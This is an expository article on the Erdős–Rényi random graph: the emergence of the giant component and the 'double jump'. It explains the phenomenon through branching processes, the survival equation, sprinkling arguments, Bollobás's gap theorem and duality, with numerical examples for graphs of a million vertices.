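# The Erdős–Rényi Giant Component and the Double Jump

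## What is a random graph, and what did Erdős and Rényi discover about it?

A random graph is a network in which chance decides which points are linked. The Hungarian mathematicians Paul Erdős (1913–1996) and Alfréd Rényi (1921–1970) began the systematic study of random graphs in 1959 and 1960. Their best-known result concerns the largest connected cluster. If links appear at random, one at a time, among n points, this cluster stays tiny until there are about half as many links as points, or one link per point on average. Soon afterwards it holds a fixed share of all the points and is called the giant component. Erdős and Rényi described this change as a "double jump" because the cluster's size passes through an intermediate order of magnitude between the two.

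### Graphs and components

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges, each of which joins two different vertices. Here, edges have no direction, and no pair of vertices has more than one edge. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges attached to it.

A small graph has seven dots, or vertices, labelled A to G. Lines, or edges, join A, B and C in a triangle, and another edge joins C to D. E and F are joined only to each other, and G has no edges. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet it, so C has degree 3, A and B have degree 2, D, E and F have degree 1, and G has degree 0. The degrees add up to 10, twice the number of edges, because every edge has two ends. The average degree, usually written c, is therefore twice the number of edges divided by the number of vertices, which here is 10/7, or about 1.43.

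A path is a sequence of edges from one vertex to another, such as the one from D through C to A. A component is a set of vertices joined by paths to one another and to no vertex outside the set, and its size is its number of vertices. The drawing has components of sizes 4, 2 and 1. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting point without using an edge twice, such as A to B to C and back to A. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. A tree with k vertices always has k − 1 edges, the fewest that can connect k vertices. E and F form a tree, and G counts as a tree of size 1. The component of A, B, C and D has four edges, one more than a tree would have, so it contains one cycle.

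A component grows only when an edge joins it to another component. Adding a sixth line to the drawing, from D to E, would merge the components of sizes 4 and 2 into one of size 6. A line from D to A would only create more cycles, since both ends already lie in the same component.

### Two models of randomness

Solomonoff and Rapoport (1951), in *Connectivity of random nets*, had already found that a random network changes abruptly from scattered points to a net with a giant component as the average number of links per point rises. The models that mathematicians use today date from the end of the 1950s.

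Erdős and Rényi (1960), in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, fix the number of vertices n and the number of edges N, and make every such graph equally likely. With four vertices there are six possible edges and fifteen ways to choose two of them, so each two-edge graph has probability 1/15. They also describe the model as a process that starts with no edges and at each step joins a randomly chosen pair of vertices that has no edge yet. They treat the number of edges as time, which is why the title refers to "evolution".

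In the other model, G(n,p), the number of edges is random. Each pair of vertices is joined by an edge with probability p, independently of the other pairs. Gilbert (1959) studied this model in *Random Graphs*, particularly the probability that the graph is connected. Erdős and Rényi credited him with it in a short 1961 summary of their own work, also titled *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*. A textbook chapter, *Uniform and Binomial Random Graphs* (2023), therefore names the pair of models after all three, although most writers still call both "Erdős–Rényi graphs".

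The 1961 summary also contains the reason why the two models agree. To produce a G(n,p) graph, one can first draw the number of edges from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and then pick a graph with that many edges, each being equally likely. G(n,p) is thus the fixed-edge model with a number of edges that varies slightly. For a million vertices and p = 1/n, the number of edges averages about 500,000 with a standard deviation of about 707. A deviation of that size changes the average degree by about 0.0014, which is far less than the difference between an average degree of 0.8 and one of 1.2.

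The two models differ on some properties, such as whether the number of edges is even, which is fixed in one model and random in the other. For the size of the largest component, however, Kang and Petrášek (2014), in *Random Graphs*, treat the models as essentially equivalent when their expected numbers of edges match. Most modern work uses G(n,p) because independent edges make the calculations easier. With p = c/n, the average degree is very nearly c.

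### Three orders of size

The 1960 theorem describes how the size of the largest component grows with n. It classifies sizes by order, ignoring constant factors, so 5 log n and 40 log n have the same order, while log n and n do not. Logarithms here are natural.

| n | log n | n^(2/3) | n^(2/3) as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

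When the number of vertices n grows from a million to a billion, log n increases by about 7, while n^(2/3) is multiplied by 100. A component of order n^(2/3) is therefore much larger than one of order log n, but it still makes up a share of the whole graph that shrinks toward zero. Only a component of order n keeps its share as the graph grows, so only it is called "giant".

### The double jump

In the 1960 paper, c is the number of edges divided by the number of vertices, which is half the average degree. Modern authors let c stand for the average degree, so their critical value is 1 rather than the paper's 1/2.

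In the subcritical case, c is fixed and below 1. With high probability (that is, with probability tending to 1 as n grows), the largest component is a tree of about (1/α)(log n − (5/2) log log n) vertices, where α = c − 1 − log c. The multiplier 1/α is about 5 when c is 0.5 and about 43 when c is 0.8, and it grows without bound as c approaches 1. Nearly all vertices lie in trees, and the few others lie in components with exactly one cycle.

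In the critical case, c = 1, α is zero and the formula breaks down. Erdős and Rényi proved that the largest tree then has order n^(2/3). They gave the same order for the largest component, but Béla Bollobás and Tomasz Łuczak fully established that result only much later, according to *Anatomy of a young giant component in the random graph* (2009).

When c is above 1, the supercritical case, one component holds about yn vertices, where y is the positive solution of 1 − y = e^(−cy), and every other component has at most order log n vertices. The fraction y depends on c but not on n, and is about 0.31 at c = 1.2, 0.58 at c = 1.5, 0.80 at c = 2 and 0.94 at c = 3. Janson, Knuth and colleagues note in *The Birth of the Giant Component* that with n log 2 edges, or roughly 0.69 edges per vertex, the giant component contains half of all the vertices.

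The order of the largest component goes from log n to n^(2/3) to n as c passes 1. Erdős and Rényi called this double jump "one of the most striking facts concerning random graphs", and in the 1961 summary they called it "the most surprising fact" of the whole investigation. They also expected these three orders to be the only possible ones, as *The Average Size of Giant Components Between the Double-Jump* recounts, but Bollobás later proved them wrong.

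A computer run gives a sense of the scale. Spencer, in *The Giant Component*, a survey for the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery, reports a typical simulation with a million vertices:

| Edges | Average degree c | Largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.8 | 168 vertices |
| 600,000 | 1.2 | 309,433 vertices |

Adding 50 percent more edges made the largest component more than 1,800 times as large. By the theorem, the largest component at c = 1.2 should contain a fraction y = 0.3137 of the vertices, or about 313,700 out of a million. The largest component in the run was within 1.4 percent of that size.

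The lower figure, 168 vertices, is of order log n even though log n is only about 14, because the multiplier at c = 0.8 is 43. The full expression gives about 313, which is too high because it describes the limit of very large n, and the terms it leaves out still matter at a million vertices. The 1960 paper also gives a formula for the expected number of trees with k vertices, n k^(k−2) c^(k−1) e^(−ck) / k!. Adding this up over all k from 168 upwards gives about 0.8, so a largest tree of 168 vertices is quite ordinary for a graph of this kind.

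The number of components changes less dramatically. Below the critical value of n/2 edges, almost every new edge joins two separate components, so the number of components falls by one per edge. A graph with a million vertices and 400,000 edges therefore has about 600,000 components. If the same rule held up to 600,000 edges, 400,000 components would remain. The correct value from Erdős and Rényi's formula is about 404,000, which is only slightly higher even though the giant component already holds nearly a third of the vertices. Erdős and Rényi did point out that the count stops falling in a straight line at n/2 edges, but it departs from that line slowly.

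### What "threshold" meant in 1960

Erdős and Rényi set out to find the number of edges N at which a typical graph with n vertices acquires each of a series of properties. By "typical" they meant that the probability tends to 1 as n grows. They called a function A(n) a threshold function for a property if the probability of the property tends to 0 whenever N/A(n) tends to 0, and tends to 1 whenever N/A(n) tends to infinity. This is weaker than the everyday sense of "threshold" because it fixes only the order of magnitude of N at which the property appears and does not require the property to appear suddenly.

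For example, the threshold for a tree with k vertices to appear somewhere in the graph is n^((k−2)/(k−1)) edges. Among a million vertices, trees with three vertices appear at around 1,000 edges and trees with four at around 10,000. The threshold for triangles is n edges, and the chance of finding one rises gradually with c instead of jumping at a single value. The number of triangles approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of rare independent events, with mean c³/6. The chance of at least one triangle is therefore about 15 percent at c = 1, 74 percent at c = 2 and 99 percent at c = 3.

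These are also statements about typical graphs, which Erdős and Rényi carefully distinguished from statements about all graphs. A graph on a million vertices can have 250 billion edges and still contain no triangle, if the vertices are split into two equal halves and every edge runs between the halves. But a random graph on a million vertices will almost certainly contain a triangle once it has a couple of million edges.

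A sharp threshold is a stronger notion, defined by two functions. A₁(n) is the number of edges around which the change occurs, and A₂(n) is the width of the change, where A₂(n)/A₁(n) must tend to 0 as n grows. The probability of the property tends to 0 if the number of edges N falls below A₁(n) by a multiple of A₂(n) that grows without bound, and to 1 if N exceeds A₁(n) by such a multiple. Erdős and Rényi's own example was connectedness, meaning that the whole graph forms a single component, for which A₁(n) is (1/2) n log n and A₂(n) is n. At (1/2) n log n + xn edges, the probability that the graph is connected tends to e^(−e^(−2x)).

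For a million vertices, this puts the change at about 6.9 million edges, where the probability is 37 percent. With one million fewer edges it is below a tenth of a percent, and with one million more it is 87 percent. The change is again sharp only in the limit. Here, one million edges is still about a seventh of 6.9 million, and that ratio shrinks only as fast as 1/log n.

A random graph also becomes connected much later than it forms a giant component. With a million vertices, the giant component appears at an average degree of 1, but connectedness requires about 13.8. Between these two points, Erdős and Rényi wrote in 1961, the small components merge one after another into the giant, with the smallest most likely to stay separate, until only isolated vertices remain outside it. After those have joined too, adding more edges brings the ratio between any two vertices' degrees close to 1.

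### The uses they had in mind

In their 1960 paper, Erdős and Rényi offered the model as a "rather simplified model" of how a country's railway, road or electricity network develops. They suggested that richer versions, with several kinds of points and connections, might describe the growth of organic structures in living matter. In their summary a year later, they added inorganic matter and social relations to these possible applications.

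Both papers note that links in real networks are not equally likely, so a realistic model needs a different assumption. In 1961, Erdős and Rényi suggested giving each possible edge its own weight, or letting the chance of a new edge depend on how many edges its two endpoints already have, but they proved nothing about these variants there. The double jump is a theorem about the case in which every missing edge is equally likely to be added next.

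## Why does the change come when the average degree reaches one?

To find the component containing a given vertex, one can start there and follow edges outward until no new vertices turn up. In G(n,p) with p = c/n, each vertex reached early in the search leads to about c new ones on average. If c is below 1, the new vertices soon run out and the component is small. If c is above 1, the search may still end early by chance, but it may also continue until it has reached a fixed share of the vertices. The critical value is c = 1, where each vertex leads to about one new vertex on average.

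### Exploring a component

In *Asymptotic normality of the size of the giant component via a random walk*, Bollobás and Riordan (2010) label each vertex in this search as unseen, active or explored. An active vertex is one that the search has found but whose neighbours it has not yet looked for. At the start, one vertex is active and all others are unseen. Each step takes an active vertex, looks for edges between it and the unseen vertices, marks any neighbours it finds as active, and marks the vertex itself as explored. When no active vertices remain, the explored vertices form the component of the starting vertex.

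In the small graph with vertices A to G, a search from D first finds C, then finds A and B from C. Exploring A and B adds no new vertices, so the search ends with a component of four vertices. The search skips the edge between A and B because both vertices are already active by the time either is explored. This doesn't affect which vertices it finds, since the edge only closes a cycle.

Bollobás and Riordan credit Karp with introducing this process to random graphs in 1990. Slightly earlier, Martin-Löf had used essentially the same process to study epidemics, in which active vertices represent infectious people and explored vertices represent people who are no longer infectious.

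The procedure is easy to analyse because each step checks only pairs of vertices that no earlier step has checked. Curien (2024), in *A random walk among random graphs*, pictures a question mark on every pair until the search reveals whether it has an edge. However the search has gone so far, each unrevealed pair has an edge with probability p, independently of the others. So if U vertices are unseen, the number of new neighbours has a binomial distribution with U trials and success probability p.

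Early in the search, U is close to n, so the number of new neighbours is approximately Poisson with mean np = c. When c = 1.2, a vertex has no new neighbours with probability 30 percent, one with 36 percent, two with 22 percent, and three or more with 12 percent.

A vertex that the search reaches along an edge has c further neighbours on average, not c − 1. The search has not yet examined the other pairs that involve the vertex, and these contribute c edges in expectation, so the vertex has c + 1 neighbours on average, including the one it was reached from. If every vertex had exactly the same number of edges, reaching a vertex along one of them would leave one fewer to follow, and a degree of 1 would produce only isolated pairs.

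### Families that die out

While many vertices are still unseen, the search behaves like a branching process. This is a family tree that starts with one individual, where each individual independently draws its number of children from the same distribution. Here a vertex's children are the new neighbours found from it, and their number is Poisson with mean c.

The first generation of children has c members on average, the second has c², and so on. With c = 0.8 the tenth generation has 0.11 members on average, and with c = 1.2 it has 6.2. For c below 1, the expected size of the whole family, including the founder, is 1/(1 − c), which is 5 at c = 0.8 and 10 at c = 0.9. Because this total is finite, the family must eventually die out. For c above 1, the average size of a generation grows without limit, but a family can still die out, for example if the founder has no children.

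Mathematicians studied this problem long before random graphs, in connection with the disappearance of surnames. In 1845 Bienaymé's *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles* correctly stated that if each man is replaced by one son or fewer on average, every family eventually dies out. If the average is above one, a family has some chance of never dying out. Bienaymé remarked on the "sort of discontinuity" between the two cases. He gave an example with an average of exactly one, in which each man is equally likely to have two sons or none. Extinction is then certain but slow, and about five families in a hundred still exist after 11 or 12 centuries.

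The English scientist Francis Galton, apparently unaware of this note, posed the surname problem in the *Educational Times* in 1873. The first answer he received was "totally erroneous", according to *Extinction of Families*, the 1874 paper he wrote with Henry Watson. Watson, a clergyman with strong mathematical training, had taken up the problem at Galton's request after that first answer.

Watson worked one generation at a time. Let m be the probability that a family dies out within r generations. A man's family dies out within r + 1 generations exactly when each of his sons' lines dies out within r generations. If he has k sons, the probability of this is m^k, and averaging over the possible numbers of sons gives the probability for r + 1 generations. In one example, Watson and Galton let a man have up to five sons, with probabilities of 0.237 for none, 0.396 for one, 0.264 for two, and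 so on, for an average of 1.25 sons. Out of a thousand surnames, 237 disappear in the first generation, 346 by the second, 410 by the third and 533 by the tenth.

In the long run, the probability of extinction settles at a value z that the averaging leaves unchanged. One such value is always z = 1, because if every son's line is certain to die out, the father's is too. From this, Watson and Galton concluded that "All the surnames, therefore, tend to extinction". They found this natural, since a lost surname never returns and every generation brings another chance of loss.

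But the further losses can shrink so fast that the total probability of extinction stays below one. In the example, the tenth generation removes only 6 of the original thousand surnames. The equation z = ((3 + z)/4)⁵ has a second solution at about 0.553, and the fraction of surnames lost levels off there, so about 447 of the thousand survive indefinitely. Jagers (2009), in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective*, finds it strange that the error stood for more than fifty years, until J. B. S. Haldane got the result basically right and J. F. Steffensen published a fully correct statement in 1930.

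### The survival equation

For the random graph, the number of children is Poisson with mean c, so an individual has k children with probability e^(−c) c^k / k!. If z is the probability that the family dies out, then

z = Σ e^(−c) (c^k / k!) z^k = e^(−c) e^(cz) = e^(−c(1−z)),

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The survival probability is y = 1 − z, and substituting it gives

1 − y = e^(−cy).

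Watson and Galton's solution z = 1 corresponds to y = 0, which satisfies this equation for every c. Whether there is also a positive solution depends on how y compares with 1 − e^(−cy):

| y | 1 − e^(−cy), c = 0.8 | 1 − e^(−cy), c = 1 | 1 − e^(−cy), c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.095 | 0.139 |
| 0.3 | 0.213 | 0.259 | 0.362 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.393 | 0.528 |
| 0.7 | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.650 |
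| 0.9 | 0.513 | 0.593 | 0.741 |

On a graph, y is a straight line with slope 1. The curve 1 − e^(−cy) also starts at zero, but with slope c, and it flattens as y increases. If c is at most 1, the curve starts no steeper than the line and then bends below it, so the two meet only at zero. If c is above 1, the curve starts above the line, but the line must eventually cross it because the curve never reaches 1. They cross only once after zero because the curve keeps flattening. For c = 1.5, they cross at y ≈ 0.583.

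When c is above 1, there are two solutions, and the positive one is the survival probability. This follows from Watson's generation-by-generation calculation, which starts with an extinction probability of 0 and raises it in each generation. The probability can never pass a value that the calculation leaves unchanged, so it settles at the smallest solution for z, which corresponds to the largest solution for y. With c = 1.5, the extinction probability rises from 0 to 0.223, 0.312, 0.356 and 0.381, and approaches 0.417.

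The equation has no solution in elementary functions, but it is easy to solve numerically:

| c | y(c) | Expected giant component, n = 1,000,000 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.176 | 176,100 | 4,100 |
| 1.2 | 0.314 | 313,700 | 2,600 |
| 1.5 | 0.583 | 582,800 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 0.797 | 796,800 | 700 |

The standard deviations follow from Bollobás and Riordan's 2010 paper, which gives a short proof that the size of the giant component in G(n,p) is approximately normally distributed. The variance of the size is y(1 − y)n/(1 − c(1 − y))². The denominator shrinks toward zero as c approaches 1, so the size is less predictable near c = 1.

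The giant component in Spencer's simulation at c = 1.2 fell about 4,300 vertices short of the expected value, which is 1.6 standard deviations if the number of edges is random. However, the simulation fixed the number of edges, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1,800 and makes the result 2.3 standard deviations low. About one run in fifty would miss by at least that much in either direction, so this graph was slightly unusual but consistent with the formula.

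### Why the exploration must stop

A branching process can continue forever, but a component has at most n vertices. Each vertex the search finds leaves one fewer to find, an effect that Spencer calls "ecological limitation". Once the search has found a fraction δ of all vertices, the next vertex has only c(1 − δ) new neighbours on average. This reduction hardly matters when the search has found a few hundred vertices out of a million, but it becomes significant if the search continues long enough.

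The course of a search that survives its early stages can be calculated. After the search has explored t vertices, a vertex is still unseen only if it has no edge to any of them, which has probability (1 − p)^t, or about e^(−ct/n). If s = t/n is the explored fraction, then about e^(−cs) of the vertices are unseen, and the remaining fraction, 1 − s − e^(−cs), is active. For a million vertices and c = 1.2, the search goes as follows:

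| Explored | Active | Unseen | Mean number of new neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8,200 | 941,800 | 1.13 |
| 100,000 | 13,100 | 886,900 | 1.06 |
| 151,900 | 14,700 | 833,300 | 1.00 |
| 200,000 | 13,400 | 786,600 | 0.94 |
| 250,000 | 9,200 | 740,800 | 0.89 |
| 300,000 | 2,300 | 697,700 | 0.84 |
| 313,700 | 0 | 686,300 | 0.82 |

The number of active vertices rises as long as each explored vertex adds more than one new vertex. It peaks when the fraction of unseen vertices has fallen to 1/c, then declines. Even at the peak, only about 1.5 percent of all vertices are active.

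The search ends when no active vertices remain, which happens when 1 − s = e^(−cs). This is the survival equation with the explored fraction s in place of y, so the probability that a search escapes early extinction equals the fraction of the graph it covers if it escapes.

The table describes an idealised search, and a real one fluctuates around it. Curien proves that these fluctuations become negligible relative to n as the graph grows. Bollobás and Riordan show that the fluctuation after t steps is typically of order √t, which is at most about a thousand for a graph with a million vertices.

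When the search of the giant component ends, 686,300 vertices in the example remain unseen. A new search among them starts with a mean of 0.82 new neighbours, so it behaves like a search in a subcritical graph and finds only a small component.

### From one vertex to the whole graph

The survival probability describes a search from a single vertex. To get from it to the share of vertices in large components, one has to bound the difference between a real search and a branching process. Bollobás and Riordan (2012) do this in *A simple branching process approach to the phase transition in G_{n,p}* by placing the search between two branching processes.

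The upper bound comes from adding fictitious vertices so that every step of the search has n candidates for new neighbours, however many real ones have been used up. The enlarged search is an ordinary branching process that contains the real search. For the lower bound, fix a number k. Until the search has found k vertices, at least n − k remain unseen. Looking at exactly n − k of these at each step gives a slightly smaller branching process, and whenever that process reaches k individuals, the real component has at least k vertices.

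With a million vertices, c = 1.2 and k = 1,000, the two processes have means of 1.2 and 1.1988 and survival probabilities of 0.3137 and 0.3122. A family with mean 1.2 has less than one chance in a billion of reaching 1,000 members and then dying out. The probability that a given vertex lies in a component of at least 1,000 vertices is therefore between 0.312 and 0.314. Since all vertices are alike, this is also the expected share of vertices in such components.

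The expected share would also be 31 percent if 31 percent of graphs were fully connected and the rest had only tiny components. Curien rules this out by considering two vertices. Suppose the first lies in a small component. Removing that component leaves a random graph on almost n vertices with the same p, in which the second vertex has almost the same chance as before of lying in a small component. Whether one vertex lies in a small component is therefore nearly independent of whether the other does, so the variance of the share tends to zero as n grows, and almost every large graph has a share close to y.

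Components of intermediate size are very rare when c is above 1. If a search at c = 1.2 has 50 active vertices early on, the chance that all 50 lines die out is 0.686^50, or about 7 in a billion. A search therefore either ends quickly or continues until the unseen vertices run short. The vertices whose searches continue all belong to one component, so the giant component has about yn vertices.

### How large components get below the threshold

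For c below 1, a search finds at most 1/(1 − c) vertices on average. But a graph with a million vertices has hundreds of thousands of components, and the largest can be far bigger than the average. Its size depends on how fast the number of components of a given size falls as that size grows.

Counting trees is enough because cycles are rare. In today's notation, Erdős and Rényi showed that the expected number of vertices on cycles tends to c³/(2(1 − c)) as n grows. This limit is 1.3 at c = 0.8 and 3.6 at c = 0.9. Each of these vertices, together with any branches attached to it, accounts for 1/(1 − c) vertices on average. Components with a cycle therefore contain, on average, only about 6 vertices in total at c = 0.8 and 36 at c = 0.9.

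The expected number of tree components with k vertices is the product of four factors, as long as k is small compared with √n:

- There are about n^k/k! ways to choose k vertices.
- There are k^(k−2) different trees on k labelled vertices, by a formula of Arthur Cayley.
- The k − 1 edges of a given tree are all present with probability (c/n)^(k−1).
- All other possible edges at these vertices are absent with probability about e^(−ck), since there are about kn of them.

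The product is the 1960 paper's formula, n k^(k−2) c^(k−1) e^(−ck) / k!. The branching process leads to the same expression. According to Spencer, a family has exactly k members with probability e^(−ck) (ck)^(k−1) / k!. Multiplying by n gives the expected number of vertices in components of size k, and dividing by k gives the expected number of components of that size.

Stirling's approximation, k! ≈ √(2πk) (k/e)^k, turns the count into

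n k^(−5/2) e^(−αk) / (c√(2π)), with α = c − 1 − log c as before.

Since α is positive unless c is exactly 1, the count falls exponentially with k at every other value of c.

Erdős and Rényi used this count, rather than a branching process, to find the giant component. The trees of all sizes together contain nearly all n vertices when c is at most 1, but not when c is above 1. At c = 1.2 and n = 1,000,000, the trees contain about 686,300 vertices, and the giant component contains the remaining 313,700.

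The count also explains why the largest component has order log n when c is below 1. At k = (log n)/α, the factor e^(−αk) equals 1/n and cancels the n in front. The expected number of trees larger than this tends to zero, so with high probability there are none. The factor k^(−5/2) makes large trees even rarer and lowers the limit by about (5/2)(log log n)/α, to the size the 1960 theorem gives. Just below that size, the expected number of trees is large, and Erdős and Rényi showed that the variance of the number of trees is small enough for at least one to exist with high probability.

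For a million vertices the theorem's formula is too high, so it is better to use the count directly. The number of trees with at least k vertices approximately follows a Poisson distribution when k is large. If its mean is N, there are no such trees with probability e^(−N). Adding up the count from k onwards gives N and hence the distribution of the largest component:

| | c = 0.8 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
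| α | 0.0231 | 0.00536 |
| Leading term, (log n)/α | 597 | 2,577 |
| With the log log n correction | 313 | 1,353 |
| Median of the largest component, from the count | 172 | 480 |
| Range that contains nine graphs in ten | 130 to 250 | 340 to 780 |

The leading term is too large by a factor of 3.5 at c = 0.8 and more than 5 at c = 0.9. The 168 vertices in Spencer's run are almost exactly the median for c = 0.8.

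The corrected formula is also far off, because it replaces log k with log log n. If k is about (log n)/α, then log k is about log log n + log(1/α), and the formula leaves out log(1/α). This term does not grow with n, so it makes no difference in the limit. But at c = 0.8 it contributes (5/2) log(1/α) = 9.4, while the correction reduces log n to 7.3. Convergence is very slow. Even with 10^100 vertices, the leading term at c = 0.8 would be about 9 percent too high.

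As c approaches 1, α shrinks roughly like (1 − c)²/2, so larger trees become more likely. At c = 1 the exponential factor disappears, and only the power k^(−5/2) limits their size. The expected number of trees with at least k vertices is then about 0.27n/k^(3/2). This falls to order 1 when k has order n^(2/3), which is the component size at the middle step of the double jump.

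## Why is there only one giant component?

There is only one giant component because two large sets of vertices have so many pairs between them that random edges soon join them. The survival equation gives the share y of vertices that lie in large components, but not the number of such components. At c = 1.2, 313,700 of a million vertices lie in large components, and the equation alone would allow either a single component of that size or three of about 100,000 each.

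### Two giants would soon merge

Suppose a graph has two components with δn vertices each. Of the roughly n²/2 pairs of vertices, (δn)² have one vertex in each component, so the next random edge joins the two components with probability about 2δ². With δ = 0.1 this is 2 percent, so joining them takes about 50 more edges on average. In a graph with a million vertices, 50 edges raise the average degree by only 0.0001.

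Spencer gives this argument under the heading "Jupiter without Saturn" and notes that instability does not prove nonexistence. The calculation shows that a given pair of giants soon merges, but not that a graph with 600,000 edges is unlikely to contain such a pair, since new large components might form out of small ones as fast as the old ones merge.

The argument also weakens quickly for smaller components. If two components have 1,000 vertices each in a graph of a million, each new edge joins them with probability 2 in a million. Joining them would take about 500,000 new edges, enough to raise the average degree by 1. Spencer knew of many proofs that the giant component is unique, but none that was both simple and rigorous.

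### Adding the edges in two rounds

Erdős and Rényi proved uniqueness in 1960 by stopping the process a little early and then adding the remaining edges. For example, if the final graph has a million vertices and 600,000 edges (c = 1.2), the process could stop at 550,000 edges (c = 1.1). About 176,100 vertices then lie in components with more than 1,000 vertices, so there are at most 176 of these components. The claim is that after the other 50,000 edges are added, a single component will almost certainly contain more than 90 percent of the 176,100 vertices.

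If no component contains more than 90 percent of the 176,100 vertices, we can divide the vertices into two groups, each with at least 5 percent of the total, that have no edges between them. As we add up the components' shares one at a time, the running total goes from 0 to 100 percent in steps of at most 90 points, so it must land somewhere between 5 and 95 percent. The components counted up to that point form one group, and the rest form the other.

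The probability that such a division exists is small for two reasons:

- There are few candidates. Each component from the first round lies entirely in one group, because its vertices are already connected. With at most 176 components, there are at most 2^176 divisions, or about 10^53.
- Each candidate is very unlikely to survive the second round. About 1,550 of the 50,000 new edges join two of the 176,100 vertices, and every one of them must fall inside a group. For a single edge, the probability of this is at most 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. For all 1,550 it is about 10^(−67).

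The product of the two numbers is far below one in a billion.

In general, let a share h of all vertices lie in components larger than A after the first round, and let the second round add εn edges. The probability that no component then contains more than a share 1 − δ of these vertices is at most about

2^(hn/A) (1 − δ/2)^(εh²n).

Both exponents are proportional to n, so the second factor dominates as n grows if A is larger than (2 log 2)/(εδh). Since A can be any constant, and h is at least the first round's survival probability, the argument works for every positive ε and δ. The largest component therefore has about yn vertices, and no other component contains a fixed fraction of the vertices.

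The first round is needed because it limits the number of divisions. Erdős and Rényi also tried the count without it, allowing all 2^n divisions of the vertices. That version guarantees a component with more than half the vertices only when the average degree exceeds about 5.5, whereas the giant component reaches that size at about 1.39.

Mathematicians now call the second round "sprinkling". *Combinatorial Properties of The Giant Under Supercritical Percolation* (2026) applies it to random subgraphs of other networks. The paper names the method after Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi, although the 1960 proof already has the same structure.

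A modern version needs far fewer edges in the second round. Markbreit (2026), in *Percolation on Finite Graphs*, notes from a course by Michael Krivelevich, first shows that for fixed c above 1, no component has a size between some multiple of log n and some fixed share βn. *Almost-2-regular random graphs* (2020) explains that large sets of vertices in supercritical graphs tend to have large boundaries, which makes them hard to separate from the giant. For example, with a million vertices and c = 1.2, a set of 10,000 vertices has on average about 11,900 edges to the rest of the graph, and it can be a component only if it has none.

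If each large component contains at least a share β of the vertices, there are at most 1/β of them, however large n is. Adding about (log n)/2 edges then merges them with probability tending to 1 as n grows. Two components with a share β each remain unconnected with probability at most about n^(−β²), which tends to zero very slowly. For a million vertices and β = 0.1, about seven edges are added and the bound is still 87 percent. The short proof therefore establishes the result in the limit, but the 1960 count also gives a useful bound for graphs of realistic size.

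### A gap in the component sizes

The two-round argument considers one edge count at a time. Bollobás (1984), in *The Evolution of Random Graphs*, proved a stronger statement about the whole process. With high probability, from shortly after n/2 edges onwards, no component has between n^(2/3)/2 and n^(2/3) vertices. For a graph with a million vertices, this range is 5,000 to 10,000.

"Shortly after" here means after a further s edges, where s is a multiple of √(log n) n^(2/3). This value of s comes from the factor e^(−αk) in the expected number of components with k vertices. Just above the critical point, α is about ε²/2, where ε = c − 1 = 2s/n. At the lower end of the gap, where k = n^(2/3)/2, the exponent αk is therefore about s²/n^(4/3). This is a multiple of log n, so the factor is a negative power of n. Bollobás showed that the factor is small enough that the expected number of components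 in the gap, summed over all sizes in the gap and all later edge counts, is close to zero.

The gap prevents new giants from forming, which the instability argument did not show. In the example with a million vertices, call a component small if it has fewer than 5,000 vertices and large if it has more than 10,000. An edge between two small components creates one with fewer than 10,000 vertices, and since no component has a size in the gap, the new one must also be small. Small components therefore never combine into a large one, so the number of large components can never rise. Once it falls to one, it stays there.

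Bollobás still had to show that the existing large components merge. He divided their vertices into pieces of at least n^(2/3) vertices, each within a single component, and then added each missing edge with probability n^(−4/3), which gives about n^(2/3)/2 new edges. Any two pieces have at least n^(4/3) pairs of vertices between them, so the probability that a new edge joins them is at least 63 percent. Treating each piece as a single vertex gives a small random graph with, on average, more than half of all possible edges. The probability that such a graph is connected tends to 1 as the number of pieces grows.

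Once the graph has n/2 + √(log n) n^(2/3) edges, exactly one component has at least n^(2/3) vertices, and every other component has at most n^(2/3)/2. This remains true as more edges are added. For a million vertices, the threshold is about 537,000 edges, or c = 1.074. For a billion, it is c = 1.009. Closer to the critical point, several large components can coexist.

These figures show where the change occurs according to the theorem, but they do not guarantee that a graph of that size has a single giant component. The proof guarantees only about √(log n)/2 pieces, which reaches ten only when the graph has about 10^174 vertices.

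The gap widens as the graph gains edges. Bollobás also proved that once the average degree reaches any fixed c above 1, no component from then on has between (3/α) log n and n^(2/3) vertices. In a graph with a million vertices, the lower limit is about 2,340 once the average degree reaches 1.2, and about 135 once it reaches 2.

Recent proofs for other networks use the same idea. *Components, large and small, are as they should be I* (2024) studies random subgraphs of networks where every vertex has the same number of links. The second round of edges could in principle join small components into a new large one, but the proof rules this out by showing that some connected part of such a component would have a size in the gap.

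### What remains outside the giant

The second-largest component is much smaller than n^(2/3). To see why, one can remove the giant component and look at the rest of the graph.

At c = 2 and n = 1,000,000, the giant component has about 796,800 vertices, leaving 203,200 outside it. Each pair of the remaining vertices still has an edge with probability 2 in a million, so their average degree is about 203,200 × 0.000002 = 0.41. This is well below 1, so the remainder is a subcritical graph. The giant component has an average degree of about 2.41, so the average for the whole graph is still 2.

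Curien proves that the graph left after removing the giant component is almost exactly an ordinary random graph. Finding the giant component reveals which pairs of vertices inside it have edges, and that no edges connect it to the other vertices. It reveals only one fact about the pairs among those other vertices, which is that they do not form a larger component. Because the remaining graph is subcritical, a component that large is so unlikely that this condition makes no difference in the limit.

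For general c, the remainder has (1 − y)n vertices and average degree x = c(1 − y). To see that x is always below 1 when c is above 1, substitute it into the survival equation 1 − y = e^(−cy), which gives

x e^(−x) = c e^(−c).

The function x e^(−x) rises until x = 1 and then falls, so it takes each positive value below its peak exactly twice, once on each side of 1. Since y is positive, x is smaller than c, so x must be the solution below 1. For c = 2, both sides of the equation equal about 0.271.

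In *Duality in inhomogeneous random graphs, and the cut metric*, Janson and Riordan (2009) call this relationship a duality principle and prove it for a much wider class of random graphs. They credit Bollobás with its first use and note that Łuczak called it the "symmetry rule". The symmetry is closest near the critical point, where removing the giant component from a graph with average degree 1 + ε leaves a graph with average degree about 1 − ε.

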